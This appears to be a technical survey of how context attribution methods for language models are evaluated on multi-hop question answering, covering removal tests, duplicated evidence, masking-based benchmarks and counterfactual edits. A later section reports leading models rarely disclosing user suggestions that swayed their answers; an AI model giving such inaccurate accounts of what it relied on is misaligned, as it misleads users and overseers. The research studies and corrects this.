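In 2024, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 HotpotQA questions with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They measured the LDS and the drops from removing the top one, three and five sentences. Across HotpotQA and two other datasets, ContextCite needed only 32 removals to match or beat attention, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out. Averaged attention came close to ContextCite with Llama-3-8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini.

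Later comparisons were less favourable. With 40 runs per question, Pan and colleagues found these drops on HotpotQA:

| Sentences removed | CAMAB | SHAP | ContextCite | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.521 | 0.475 | 0.429 | 0.024 |
| 3 | 0.676 | 0.614 | 0.591 | 0.062 |
| 5 | 0.717 | 0.648 | 0.632 | 0.103 |

Here SHAP beat ContextCite, although Cohen-Wang and colleagues had found the opposite with the same kind of measure. The number of runs may partly explain the difference. With only 20 runs, ContextCite did better than SHAP on Pan and colleagues' other measure, which compares the model's answers before and after removal. The implementations also differed, and the best method in each paper was the one that paper introduced.

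Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, avoided the question of which scores are right. They took a large model's own leave-one-out scores as the standard and looked for cheaper ways to approximate them. For Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, exact scores need about 41 extra runs per question, one for each sentence. AttriBoT saves computation in several ways:

- **Caching.** When two inputs begin with the same text, the model reuses its calculations for that text. This made scoring about 1.6 times faster.
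- **Scoring paragraphs first.** AttriBoT removes whole paragraphs, keeps the few with the largest effects, and scores sentences only within those. The effect of removing a paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' separate effects.
- **Using a smaller model.** A smaller Llama model scores the sentences by their effect on the response that the 70B model wrote. Its scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the large model's when it had 8 billion parameters, and 0.88 when it had 1 billion.

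Together, these techniques made scoring more than 300 times faster, and average precision against HotpotQA's human annotations was only 10% lower than with exact leave-one-out scores.

The correlation of 0.97 is for sentences in the same paragraph, so it doesn't show that effects add up across hops. In the running example, the separate effects of A and B add up to twice the effect of removing both. Scoring paragraphs first should still find both A and B, since removing either one has a large effect. This can fail when the input repeats a fact, so Liu and colleagues advise removing duplicates beforehand.

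The agreement between large and small models is harder to interpret. Both may depend on the same sentences, or the scores may largely reflect which sentences make a given response easier to predict for almost any model. If only the 70B model had memorized an answer, the smaller model's scores would wrongly attribute that answer to the passages. An overall correlation could hide such cases, because most sentences in a HotpotQA input have little effect on either model.

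AT2 reduces the computation by training once and reusing the result. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained it on 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. Scoring a new HotpotQA response from Llama-3.1-8B then took less than half the time of a single run. They tested AT2 with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on 400 examples from each of four datasets, including HotpotQA. Averaged over the datasets, its top-five drop and LDS were comparable to those of ContextCite's approach with many removals, and better than those of averaged attention or gradients. They acknowledge that attention weights do not capture interactions between tokens, so AT2 could score A and B highly without showing that the model needs them together.

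The AT2 paper also tested whether the scores could improve answers. For 4,000 HotpotQA questions, AT2 scored whole passages, and the model was asked each question again with only the k highest-scoring ones. Answer F1 was higher than with all the passages, and it improved more than when passages were chosen by averaged attention or by ContextCite's approach with 32 removals. ContextCite's own pruning test, on 1,000 HotpotQA questions with Llama-3-8B, had also improved F1.

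Pruning resembles a sufficiency test, so it can expose a method that misses passage A. But it measures whether the new answer is correct, not whether the scores explain the old one. Giving the model only the two gold passages also worked much better than giving it all ten, and choosing those passages required no information about the model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain that pruning helps when a model found the right passages but distractors made it misread them, and not when it relied on the wrong passages. In the second case, a faithful method would keep the wrong passages, while a method that only looked for relevant text might replace them and improve the answer.

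## When the same fact appears in several places

Suppose we add an eleventh passage to the input in the running example, and it also states that Ilse Brandt composed *Velmara*. The model now gives "Torne" a probability of 0.9 whenever the input contains passage B and at least one of the two passages that name the composer, and 0.1 otherwise. The attribution scores change even though the model still needs the same two facts.

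Leave-one-out gives passage A and its copy zero each, because removing either one leaves the other. Passage B still gets 0.8. Shapley values average over the six orders in which the three passages can be added. Passage B completes the pair of facts in the four orders where it isn't first, so it gets 0.8 × 4/6, or about 0.53. Passage A completes the pair only in the order B, A, copy, so it gets 0.8 × 1/6, or about 0.13, and the copy gets the same.

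| Method | Without the copy (A, B) | With the copy (A, copy, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.8, 0.8 | 0, 0, 0.8 |
| Shapley | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.13, 0.13, 0.53 |
| Best linear formula | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |

Under Shapley values, the composer fact's total credit falls from 0.4 to 0.27 with one added copy and to 0.2 with two, although the model can't answer without that fact. MaxShapley avoids this by dividing the credit among key points first. With equal weights, the composer fact keeps half the total, which passage A and its copy share. Patel and colleagues designed the method so that the more relevant of two overlapping sources gets more credit. This is a sensible rule for dividing a payment, but it relies on a separate model's relevance ratings, so it doesn't show which copy the answering model used.

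### Three questions that removal can confuse

Leave-one-out and Shapley values can't show this either. One model might take the composer's name from passage A and use the copy only if A is missing, a second might do the reverse, and a third might always blend the two. All three could give "Torne" the same probability for every combination of passages. Leave-one-out, Shapley values, interaction terms and surrogates use only those probabilities, so they would give all three models the same scores. Attention weights might differ between the models, but no removal test could confirm that the difference reflected how each model used the passages.

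A real model might do slightly better with passage A alone than with the copy alone. Its scores would then favour A, but they wouldn't show which passage the model used when it had both.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, separate three questions:

- **Region necessity:** does the answer change when one region of the input is removed?
- **Fact dependence:** does it change when every region stating the fact is removed?
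- **Source attribution:** which region did the model take the fact from?

The difference between the first two matters because a second copy of a fact can make a model that combines facts look like one that takes a shortcut. The table compares the running example with the model that picks the only birthplace in the input.

| Deleted | Combines the facts | Picks the only birthplace |
|---|---|---|
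| Passage A | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Copy of A | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Passage A and its copy | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Passage B | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Deleting one passage at a time can't distinguish the two models. Neither model needs passage A, but only the first model needs the fact that A states. The copy also makes the check of deleting only the second-ranked passage unreliable. If that passage is A, deleting it while the copy remains has no more effect than deleting a distractor.

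### How often copies occur in long documents

Randl and colleagues acknowledge that one step of their method treats documents as independent, which is unrealistic because documents retrieved for the same query tend to overlap. Yuan and colleagues measured how often such overlap affects an evaluation. Their audit covers long visual documents, such as reports and financial filings with charts and tables, not the Wikipedia passages of HotpotQA or MuSiQue.

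They break each question into fact units, the individual facts needed to work out the answer. A simple lookup has one unit, while a ratio and the running example each have two. A unit's equivalent evidence set contains the gold regions that establish it and all its strict copies, which are other regions that state the same value for the same entity. The set excludes loose copies, such as "about a third" for 33%, and regions that establish the fact only in combination.

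In one example, a question asks what share of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The gold evidence is a chart on page 7, but the same figure, 92%, also appears in that page's text and twice on page 34.

The audit used two benchmarks. MMLongBench-Doc consists of questions about long PDFs, with labels for the pages that contain the evidence. In MMDocRAG, a model receives 15 candidate quotes, some of them images, and is scored on which ones it cites.

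| Sample | Questions | Share with a strict copy outside the gold evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MMLongBench-Doc, main sample | 154 | 19.5% |
| MMLongBench-Doc, development sample | 54 | 42.6% |
| MMDocRAG | 196 | 28.1% |

The researchers used the development sample to settle their rules and treated its higher rate as an upper reference. Copies were most common in financial reports, where 14 of 26 questions had one, and rare in tutorial slides, where 1 of 24 did. Among questions with evidence on two pages, 29% had a copy. One would expect a higher rate for multi-hop questions in general, since each extra fact may also appear elsewhere.

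The annotator was Claude, a language model following a written protocol. Two people independently checked 60 questions and confirmed nearly all the copies Claude had found. In each benchmark, they also both found copies for 2 of the 15 questions that Claude had labelled copy-free. Correcting for this raises the rates to 30–33% for MMLongBench-Doc and 34–36% for MMDocRAG, but 15 questions are too few for a precise correction. The original figures are probably too low, partly because the search relied on text and could miss a fact that appeared only in a picture.

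### The effect on retrieval and citation scores

A search program that returns page 34 for the mudslinging question has found the answer, but the benchmark counts this as a miss. Yuan and colleagues looked at 46 questions with a strict copy on another page. BM25, a standard keyword search program, ranked a gold page first for 19.6% of them. This rose to 43.5% when they accepted any page in the equivalent set. For ColQwen2, which searches images of pages, the share rose from 43.5% to 56.5%. Over all 208 questions, the gain for the four programs they tested was only 3 to 5 percentage points.

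A second problem with citation scores is that the gold quotes often repeat each other. A model that cites one sufficient quote loses recall for omitting another that repeats it. The researchers rescored 91 published systems on MMDocRAG, accepting valid copies and treating a gold quote as found if the cited copies covered its facts. This reversed the order of 11.4% of pairs among the 65 systems with an original F1 of at least 0.5.

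GPT-4.1 stayed in first place, but some other systems' ranks changed a lot. Claude-3.5-Sonnet, which cited an average of 4.7 quotes per question, fell from 9th to 19th. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned for the task rose from 20th to 4th, and the fine-tuned Qwen models averaged only 1.5 to 2.0 quotes. The original measure had therefore favoured systems that cited every copy. Comparing attribution scores with gold evidence could introduce the same bias, because a method that ranks one good copy highly can score lower than one that spreads credit over several.

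### Masking one place and masking all of them

For the masking experiment, Yuan and colleagues selected 157 fact units from MMLongBench-Doc: 59 with copies and 98 controls whose key number or phrase seemed to appear only in the gold region. The main test used six pages per item, including the gold page and, where there was one, a page with a copy. They covered the relevant lines with grey boxes. For Qwen3-4B, which read only the text, they replaced each masked run of lines with a marker.

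The table covers items with copies that each model answered correctly before masking. The last column is the share of those answers that stayed correct when the gold region was masked but became wrong when every annotated place was masked.

| Model | Items | Correct with gold region masked | Correct with every place masked | Missed dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% | 55.2% |
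| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% | 46.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (text) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% |

So for 41–56% of the correct answers, masking one region would make it look unnecessary even though the answer depended on the fact it stated. Masking random lines of the same total area changed only 3.7–10.1% of answers, so the damage to the page doesn't explain the result. With the text model, masking only the copies left 76.0% of answers correct, the same share as masking only the gold region, so we can't tell from these figures which place the model had read.

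These samples are small, and the researchers chose inputs that contained a copy, so the percentages don't apply to questions in general. Two models also failed a check that the researchers had set in advance. Among controls that a model couldn't answer without the document, no more than 20% of correct answers were supposed to survive masking the gold region, but 20.4% survived for InternVL3 and 28.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol. In most of these cases, the fact was still elsewhere in the input, such as in a picture. These answers survive both kinds of masking, so they make the missed dependence look smaller. The effect is large enough in all four models that there is little doubt it exists, but its size is uncertain.

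A system can also use masking to decide whether to answer. EVICT, a method that Yuan and colleagues examined, masks the region a model cites and withholds the answer if masking doesn't change it. If Qwen2.5-VL had always cited the gold region, this rule would have withheld 86.2% of its correct answers when a copy was present, compared with 15.7% for the controls. The model's actual citations were so poorly placed that the researchers drew no conclusion about how such systems perform.

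They also ran ContextCite with the text model and 128 random removals per item. When there was a copy, the best-ranked gold block of text had an average rank of 13.0, compared with 2.7 for the controls. That block received about a third of the score of a control's gold block, but all the places stating the fact together received about as much as a control's gold block. ContextCite therefore detected the fact but divided its credit among those places, just as the best linear formula for the running example divides the composer fact's 0.4 between A and its copy. The rankings were only moderately stable between 64 and 128 removals, so these results are better evidence about the average than about any one question.

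### Finding the copies automatically

Benchmarks rarely list equivalent evidence sets, so Yuan and colleagues built a program to find them:

1. A model reads the region being tested and writes down the fact it provides, along with key strings such as names and numbers.
2. A search collects other blocks of text on pages that contain a key string or closely match the fact.
3. The model checks whether each block states the same fact on its own.
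4. The program masks the original region and every block that passed the check.

The program found only 55% of the pages with copies, even after a reviewer credited it with ten copies that the annotator had overlooked, and 68% of the pages it selected were correct. It still worked fairly well for masking, which requires finding only the copies in the input. For the first two models in the table and Qwen3-4B, the share of answers that survived fell from 76–86% to 32–38%, which is 78% of the reduction achieved by masking the annotated blocks. Masking unrelated text of the same area had little effect.

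Skipping the check and masking every block with a key string removed even more answers, but it masked three times the area. Only 27% of the extra blocks it masked were copies, compared with 61% for the full program. This imprecision would be a serious problem for multi-hop questions. In the running example, "Ilse Brandt" is a key string for passage A, but it also appears in passage B. Masking every block with that name would remove both facts, so the test could no longer show whether the model needed the fact in passage A.

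Finding every copy of each fact may not be enough for a multi-hop question. Suppose another passage says that the composer of *Velmara* was born in Torne, without naming her. It states neither of the two facts, so a search for copies would miss it, and the model could still use it to answer after the copies were removed. *Mitigating False-Negative Contexts in Multi-Document Question Answering with Retrieval Marginalization* (Ni, Gardner and Dasigi, 2021) gives a real example in which the marked evidence requires a subtraction but an unmarked passage supports the answer directly. To test whether a model depends on a chain of facts, researchers would need to look for other ways to reach the answer as well as copies of each step.

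### Copies in HotpotQA and other text datasets

There is less evidence about text datasets, and the available counts measure different things. In *RARE*, Cho and Lee (2026) split Wikipedia passages from HotpotQA and documents from three specialized collections into individual facts, then used a language model to check whether another passage in the same collection stated the same fact.

| Collection | Facts repeated in another passage |
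|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages from HotpotQA | 1.4% |
| US law | 25.1% |
| Patents | 49.7% |
| Financial filings | 63.2% |

The HotpotQA figure probably understates the problem for real questions. It comes from a random sample of 3,218 passages, which would often include a passage but omit the related article that repeats its facts. HotpotQA's distractors, by contrast, were chosen for their similarity to the question.

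In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined such passages in data for training search programs, where each HotpotQA question came with about 20 passages labelled irrelevant. They used GPT-4o-mini to find possible mistakes in these labels and GPT-4o to recheck them. They found at least one relevant passage labelled irrelevant for 4,756 of 84,516 HotpotQA questions (5.6%). The rate was 12.3% for FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and 32.8% for Natural Questions. The share of HotpotQA inputs with a copy of a needed fact in a distractor could be lower than 5.6%, because a relevant passage isn't necessarily a copy and each input has only eight distractors.

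The high rate for Natural Questions partly reflects its longer lists of about 98 passages per question. Its annotations are also incomplete. *Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2021) points out that they cover passages from certain Wikipedia articles, though other articles may contain the same evidence. A common workaround is to accept any passage containing the answer, but a passage can contain an answer such as "seven" without being relevant to the question.

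Copies of a fact within a single document may be much more common. Ni and colleagues checked 50 questions from IIRC, a dataset whose questions require information from linked Wikipedia articles. For more than half, they found an unmarked sentence in the same document that repeated the information in the gold evidence. HotpotQA uses only the opening paragraphs of articles, which leaves less room for repetition, but Ni and colleagues also show a HotpotQA question with equivalent evidence in an unmarked document.

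These counts help interpret the deletion experiments by Tao and colleagues, in which removing a piece of HotpotQA's gold evidence made a correct answer wrong only 16.6% of the time. If only a few percent of questions have a copy in a distractor, such copies can't explain most of the answers that stayed correct, and memory and shortcuts are more likely causes. However, Tao and colleagues deleted only the marked sentences from a HotpotQA passage, so a restatement elsewhere in that passage could also have kept some answers correct.

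None of these counts covers MuSiQue. In Li and colleagues' question about Ratata, two sentences connected the singer with the group, which suggests that facts are repeated in MuSiQue too, but one example isn't enough to estimate how often.

### When masking creates the gold evidence

Some benchmarks use masking to decide what counts as gold evidence. De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) did this in *DocAttriBench* for about 296,000 questions about document pages. Their program divides a page into elements such as paragraphs and tables, masks each in turn, and measures how much the average log-probability of the answer's tokens falls. This drop is a leave-one-out score on the log scale, and the element with the highest score becomes the gold evidence.

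A filter then discards a question if the highest score is below 0.1 or exceeds the second highest by less than 0.1. De Grandis and colleagues wanted to exclude answers that appear in several places, depend on scattered evidence, or can't be found on the page. They acknowledge that the method assumes each answer has a single region of evidence.

Applying these rules to the running example, with "Torne" as a single token, gives a strange result:

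| Input | Scores | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.20, 2.20 | Discarded because of the tie |
| A, a copy of A, and B | 0, 0, 2.20 | Kept, with B as the only gold evidence |
| A and B, each with a copy | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Discarded because no score is high enough |

The filter correctly rejects the original two-hop question because its evidence is not in a single region. But if a copy of passage A is added, the filter accepts the question and the gold evidence omits the first hop. An attribution method that credited A would then lose precision, even though A contains the fact needed for that hop.

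De Grandis and colleagues checked their regions on 1,600 examples. Masking the chosen region made the answer less likely in 98.8% of cases with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 88.9% with InternVL2.5-8B. The Qwen figure is close to guaranteed, because they had used the same model to choose the regions. The InternVL figure is better evidence that the regions matter to other models. Human annotators also agreed with the choices more than 95% of the time on some of the source datasets after filtering. All these results cover only the questions that the filter kept.

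Of the single-page MMLongBench-Doc questions that Yuan and colleagues had annotated, DocAttriBench included 78 of 115 without a copy (68%) and 11 of 30 with one (37%). They didn't have the filter's records, so they can't be sure that the filter caused the difference, but the gap appeared for every type of evidence. The regions were mostly accurate, and 40 of the 45 they could check covered the gold evidence.

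A benchmark like this favors removal methods. It uses a removal score to define the right answer, and it leaves out many of the questions where removal fails because a fact appears twice. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a method would find both hops of a multi-hop question, or would work on a financial report that states the same figure in several tables.

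## Predicting what the model does when facts are changed

A researcher can change a fact instead of deleting it and see whether the answer changes to match. Suppose one of the distractors in the running example states that another composer, Marta Kell, was born in Hale. If we edit passage A so that Kell composed *Velmara*, the correct answer becomes "Hale". A model that combines the facts should switch to this answer, while a model that ignores passage A should still answer "Torne". *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses edits like this one on multi-hop lookup questions about invented entities. Each edit changes the fact behind one hop so that the input still leads to an answer.

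Changing a fact can give a different result from deleting it. For example, a model may have memorized who composed *Velmara* but still answer from the input when the two conflict. Editing passage A would change its answer, but deleting the passage would not. A high score for A would correctly predict the effect of the edit but not of the deletion. The edit shows that passage A can control the answer, but not that it did so originally, when the passage matched what the model had memorized.

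### A test based on realistic edits

Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, used edited facts to test attribution scores. Their procedure has three steps:

1. State a hypothesis about how the model answers a question, such as that it compares two properties.
2. Edit the relevant facts into realistic alternatives, run the model on each version, and record whether its behaviour fits the hypothesis.
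3. Add up the attribution scores of the relevant tokens in the *unedited* input, and predict that the hypothesis holds if the total is above a threshold.

Good scores should predict the behaviour recorded in the second step, although the attribution method never processes the edited versions.

In one HotpotQA example, the question was whether two films were both documentaries, and the model correctly answered yes. Ye and colleagues replaced "documentary" with "romance" in one passage, in the other, and in both, and the model still answered yes every time. Yet integrated gradients had given high scores to "documentary" in both passages, as had DiffMask, which learns which tokens it can hide without changing the answer. A user would naturally conclude from those scores that the model had compared the two words. Ye and colleagues' own method, which scores pairs of tokens, assigned most of the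 importance to links with the question and little to "documentary". Its scores looked less plausible but predicted the model's behaviour better.

### Scoring pairs of tokens

This method builds on Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, who wanted to know which attention weights affect a model's output. A large weight need not matter. In one of their BERT examples, the markers that separate sentences had large weights but contributed little to the prediction. Hao and colleagues therefore applied integrated gradients to the attention weights instead of the input:

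score = A · (1/m) Σₖ ∂F/∂A, with the slope at step k taken at (k/m)A

Here A is an attention weight between two tokens, F is the model's output, and m is 20. The weights grow from zero, where no token attends to any other, to their actual values. A link scores highly if its weight is large and the output is sensitive to it.

The version that Ye and colleagues started from scales up the attention weights in every layer at the same time. But weights in higher layers normally depend on what the lower layers compute, so setting them all by hand can distort the gradients. Ye and colleagues instead scaled one layer at a time and let the model compute the others as usual. They then summed the results over all heads and layers to get one score for each pair of tokens.

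In the running example, a link between "Ilse Brandt" in passage A and the same name in passage B could show where the model connected the two facts. Single-token scores could show only that both names mattered. However, these pair scores are not interaction terms, so a link between the question and "Torne" could score highly even if the model needed only passage B.

### Results on HotpotQA

Ye and colleagues tested a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on HotpotQA. They hypothesized that the model answers yes/no questions by comparing the two properties in the question. One question asks whether Ulrich Walter and Léopold Eyharts were both from Germany, and the passages describe one as German and the other as serving in the French Air Force. The researchers tried every combination of "French" and "German" in the two places, which gave four versions of each of 50 questions. The correct answer is not the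 same for all four, so a model that never changes its answer isn't comparing the properties. The model changed its answer at least once for 52% of the questions.

For bridge questions, the hypothesis was that the model uses the whole question rather than a shortcut based on its main clause. One question asks for the fight song of the university whose main campus is in Lawrence, Kansas. Two of the researchers each added a sentence that fitted only the main clause, such as one naming the fight song of the University of Texas. The correct answer stayed the same, but the model's answer changed for 56% of 50 questions. The experiment had 150 inputs, including the originals. A large share of the question's total attribution score on the main clause counted as a prediction that the model used a shortcut.

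The table shows how well each method predicted the model's behaviour. Archipelago estimates the joint effect of tokens by masking nearly everything else.

| Method | What it scores | Yes/no accuracy | Yes/no AUROC | Bridge accuracy | Bridge AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict the more common outcome | – | 52% | – | 56% | – |
| Model's confidence in its answer | – | 64% | 0.498 | 66% | 0.659 |
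| LIME | tokens | 72% | 0.736 | 74% | 0.714 |
| SHAP | tokens | 72% | 0.705 | 76% | 0.750 |
| Integrated gradients | tokens | 72% | 0.752 | 72% | 0.779 |
| DiffMask | tokens | 66% | 0.602 | 68% | 0.623 |
| Archipelago | token groups | 56% | 0.532 | 62% | 0.575 |
| Attention attribution, all layers at once | pairs | 66% | 0.636 | 72% | 0.791 |
| Attention attribution, layer by layer | pairs | 84% | 0.879 | 78% | 0.817 |

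The layer-by-layer method did best in both experiments. With 50 questions, its 12-point lead in accuracy on yes/no questions is six questions, and its lead over SHAP on bridge questions is one question. Its advantage was statistically significant against every other method on yes/no questions, but not against SHAP, integrated gradients or the original pairwise method on bridge questions.

The accuracy figures are too high for every method, because Ye and colleagues chose each threshold to give the best accuracy on the same questions used to measure it. For yes/no questions, the model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.498, no better than chance. Yet its accuracy at the best threshold was 64%, well above the 52% from always predicting the more common outcome. AUROC is therefore the more reliable measure here.

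### Did pairs really do better than single tokens?

Ye and colleagues conclude that scoring pairs of tokens suits these questions better than scoring single tokens, because answering them involves matching the question with several pieces of text. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments support one pairwise method more than pairwise methods in general. On yes/no questions, two other pairwise methods, the original attention method and Archipelago, did worse than LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, which score single tokens. Archipelago may have done poorly because its masking can leave an input that makes no sense.

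The predictions also did not use most of the information in the pairs. For each relevant token, Ye and colleagues added up the scores of all the pairs containing it, whatever the other token was. The layer-by-layer method may therefore have done well because it estimated each token's total importance more accurately.

The layer-by-layer method's lead also shrank on a larger set of 276 SQuAD questions, where the task was to predict whether misleading sentences would change the answer. Its accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 69.4% for the original version and 67.7% for LIME.

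Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, tested the layer-by-layer method again on BERT and BART, another early language model, using two tasks: checking claims and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They trained a second model to predict the first model's outputs using its explanations. Pairs of longer text spans helped most in 9 of 12 comparisons and improved F1 by up to 7.9 points. But in most cases, removing the tokens in the layer-by-layer method's top pairs changed the prediction less often than removing random tokens. Whether pairs look better than single tokens therefore depends on the test and on how long the text in each pair is.

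### What the test can miss

An attribution method could pass the yes/no experiment without finding both passages, because the prediction uses the total score of the two property words, and one word's score could be enough to reach the threshold. The label for the model's behaviour has the same weakness. A model that checked only whether Eyharts was German would be labelled as comparing the two men, because its answer would change in some versions. The four versions are enough to detect this, since they are the same four combinations needed to calculate an interaction term, but the yes-or-no label discards that information.

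The bridge experiment is less relevant to whether passage scores are right. It uses only the scores of the words in the question, so it doesn't test how much credit a method gives to the first passage.

Writing realistic edits is also hard. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their edits to the documentary question produced an unlikely romance film about smoking. If the input repeats a fact and only one copy is edited, the copies contradict each other, and the answer may depend on which one the model uses.

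This kind of test can only reveal behaviour that the researcher thought to look for. When Ye and colleagues changed the order of the passages, the model often changed its answer. They suspected that the model favoured certain positions, a preference that the attribution methods could not show.

### Tests on generative models

RoBERTa picks its answer from the passages, while most current models generate text. The studies that extended this approach to generative models also changed the task, so they don't directly repeat the HotpotQA experiments.

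Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, automated the editing. They masked the 10% of tokens with the highest attribution scores and had a second model fill the gaps with text meant to change the first model's classification. If the classification stayed the same, they masked another 10%, up to a total of 50%. A method did well if replacing a few of its top tokens was enough to change the classification.

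They tested Gemma-2b, a 2-billion-parameter model, on 200 examples from each of three classification datasets. The table shows the average percentage of tokens masked when using one of their three editing models. The fine-tuned version received extra training for each dataset, while the general version had only been trained to follow instructions.

| Method | Fine-tuned, film reviews | General, film reviews | General, news topics |
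|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 33.5 | 41.4 | 46.6 |
| Erasing one token at a time | 35.5 | 40.8 | 45.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 44.7 | 45.7 |
| Random tokens | 44.6 | 44.8 | 44.9 |

Integrated gradients did about as well as random choice in all three columns. For the general model on news topics, no method consistently beat random choice across the three editors. The 50% limit makes the differences look smaller, because an example whose classification never changes still counts as 50.

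The experiment gives better evidence for using natural edits. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh counted an input as abnormal if the model assigned it a lower probability than it assigned to 99% of the original sentences. For the general model, replacing tokens with a marker for unknown text made at least 97% of inputs abnormal, while the editing models made at most 11% abnormal. The ranking of attribution methods was similar with all three editors but varied much more with deletion and masking. The type of replacement hardly affected the fine-tuned model, so results from fine-tuned models may not carry over to general ones.

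In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) used a task closer to question answering. They gave five models of up to 7 billion parameters passages with false facts, such as one that places a Welsh football club's headquarters in Ankara. If a model that knows the real location answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage. They then measured how well the five highest token scores predicted whether the model had answered from the passage or from memory.

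None of the methods predicted well what the model would do when facts were changed. Masking one token at a time removed about 20% of the uncertainty in a typical case. Integrated gradients and attention weights removed only about 9%, even though both had done well on removal tests in the same study. When an input contained two passages with different false answers, the best method used the attention head that most favoured the model's answer over the alternative. It removed about 25% of the uncertainty about which passage the model had used. With long passages, the attention-based methods tended to favour the first passage, while the other two favoured the second, even after the researchers swapped the passages.

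These passages are alternative sources of the answer, so finding the right one mostly means finding which passage the answer came from. In the running example, a method could do well by always crediting passage B and never passage A.

Another approach is to change the question instead of the facts. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked GPT-5-mini to predict how three smaller models would answer a second question about the same SQuAD passage. It made these predictions for 1,204 pairs of questions, with and without an explanation of the first answer. Explanations that named the sentence with the highest attribution score improved its accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points, while those that named the top token made almost no difference.

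A model's written reasoning improved accuracy by even more, 18 to 24 points. However, Llama-3-8B's reasoning improved predictions by 24 points for Llama and by an average of 18 for the other models. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage that applied to any model. Attribution scores might help for the same reason, so better predictions don't prove that an explanation is faithful.

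### Asking the model what it relied on

A model can also report which information its answer depended on. Removal can check such a report, as in *Did the Model Use That?*. Suppose a user asks which character Patrick Duffy played in *Dallas* and wrongly suggests J.R. Ewing. If the model answers "J.R. Ewing", the researchers remove the suggestion and ask four more times. They then apply these rules:

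- The suggestion was **influential** if the model's original answer matched it and at most one of the four new answers did.
- It was **not influential** if the original answer did not match it, or if at least three of the new answers did.
- If the original answer and exactly two of the new answers matched it, the case is **not scored**.

The model ends each response with a line naming the information it relied on, or "none". Its balanced accuracy is the average of the rate at which it names influential information and the rate at which it leaves out information that wasn't influential.

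On 1,708 questions with user suggestions, eleven leading models had balanced accuracies of only 0.50 to 0.66. Nine of them named 1–31% of the suggestions that had influenced them, including Claude Opus 5.5 (10%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (17%). GPT-5 mini named 71%, but it also named 65% of the suggestions that had not influenced it.

The paper's method, CREDIT, keeps a model's reasoning and answer but rewrites the final line to report the results of the removals, then fine-tunes the model on the edited responses. This raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy on user suggestions from 0.49 to 0.86, and all four trained models reached at least 0.85. When Qwen3-8B was instead trained to acknowledge the influence in its written reasoning, those acknowledgements had a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but the final line stayed at 0.50.

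Part of this task is easy, because a model that repeats a wrong suggestion has usually been influenced by it. The task is harder when the answer matches the suggestion and the model must report whether it would have given that answer anyway. On these harder cases, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.77. The improvement also extended to long passages arguing for a wrong answer, where balanced accuracy rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84.

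When two pieces of information supported different answers, three trained models scored 0.75–0.79, up from 0.61–0.67. But a simple rule that named a piece whenever the model gave the answer that piece supported scored 0.82–0.96.

That rule and the definition of influence both fail on the first hop of a multi-hop question, because they require each piece of information to support a known answer. In the running example, passage B supports "Torne", but passage A names only a composer. One could instead check whether the model's original answer changes when each passage is removed. If the model originally answered "Torne", this test would label each passage influential about 95% of the time. But like leave-one-out scores, the labels would not show that the model needs the passages together, and would miss the first hop if the input contained a copy of passage A.

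The paper acknowledges that detecting information that matters only jointly would require removing pieces in combination. For ten passages, removing each one separately requires 40 extra answers from the model, and removing every pair requires another 180. A model trained on labels from single removals would learn to leave out the composer fact whenever the input stated it twice.

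## Planted evidence and models that write out their reasoning

With a real dataset, a passage may have an unnoticed copy, an annotator may have marked the wrong sentence, or the model may have learned the answer in training. Some researchers avoid these problems by writing the evidence themselves and planting it in the input.

RULER is a collection of artificial tasks for long inputs. Its simplest task hides sentences such as "The special magic number for X is Y" in unrelated essays and asks for the number. Its variable-tracking task scatters assignments such as X1 = 12345 and X2 = X1 through irrelevant text, and the model has to follow the chain. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested attribution methods on both tasks. They measured the recovery rate, the share of the planted evidence's tokens that a method ranks in the top 10% of the input.

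Another approach is to plant the distractors. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* takes arithmetic word problems and inserts the words "Unrelated sentence." among the original sentences, which serve as the gold evidence. Under its coverage measure, the original sentences should share the credit about equally. If there are four, each should get 25%, and a sentence counts as covered if it gets between 12.5% and 37.5%.

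A third dataset, ProsQA, consists of made-up facts such as "Every jelpus is a tumpus". Each question asks which of two categories something belongs to. A chain of facts leads to the right category, and the other facts are distractors.

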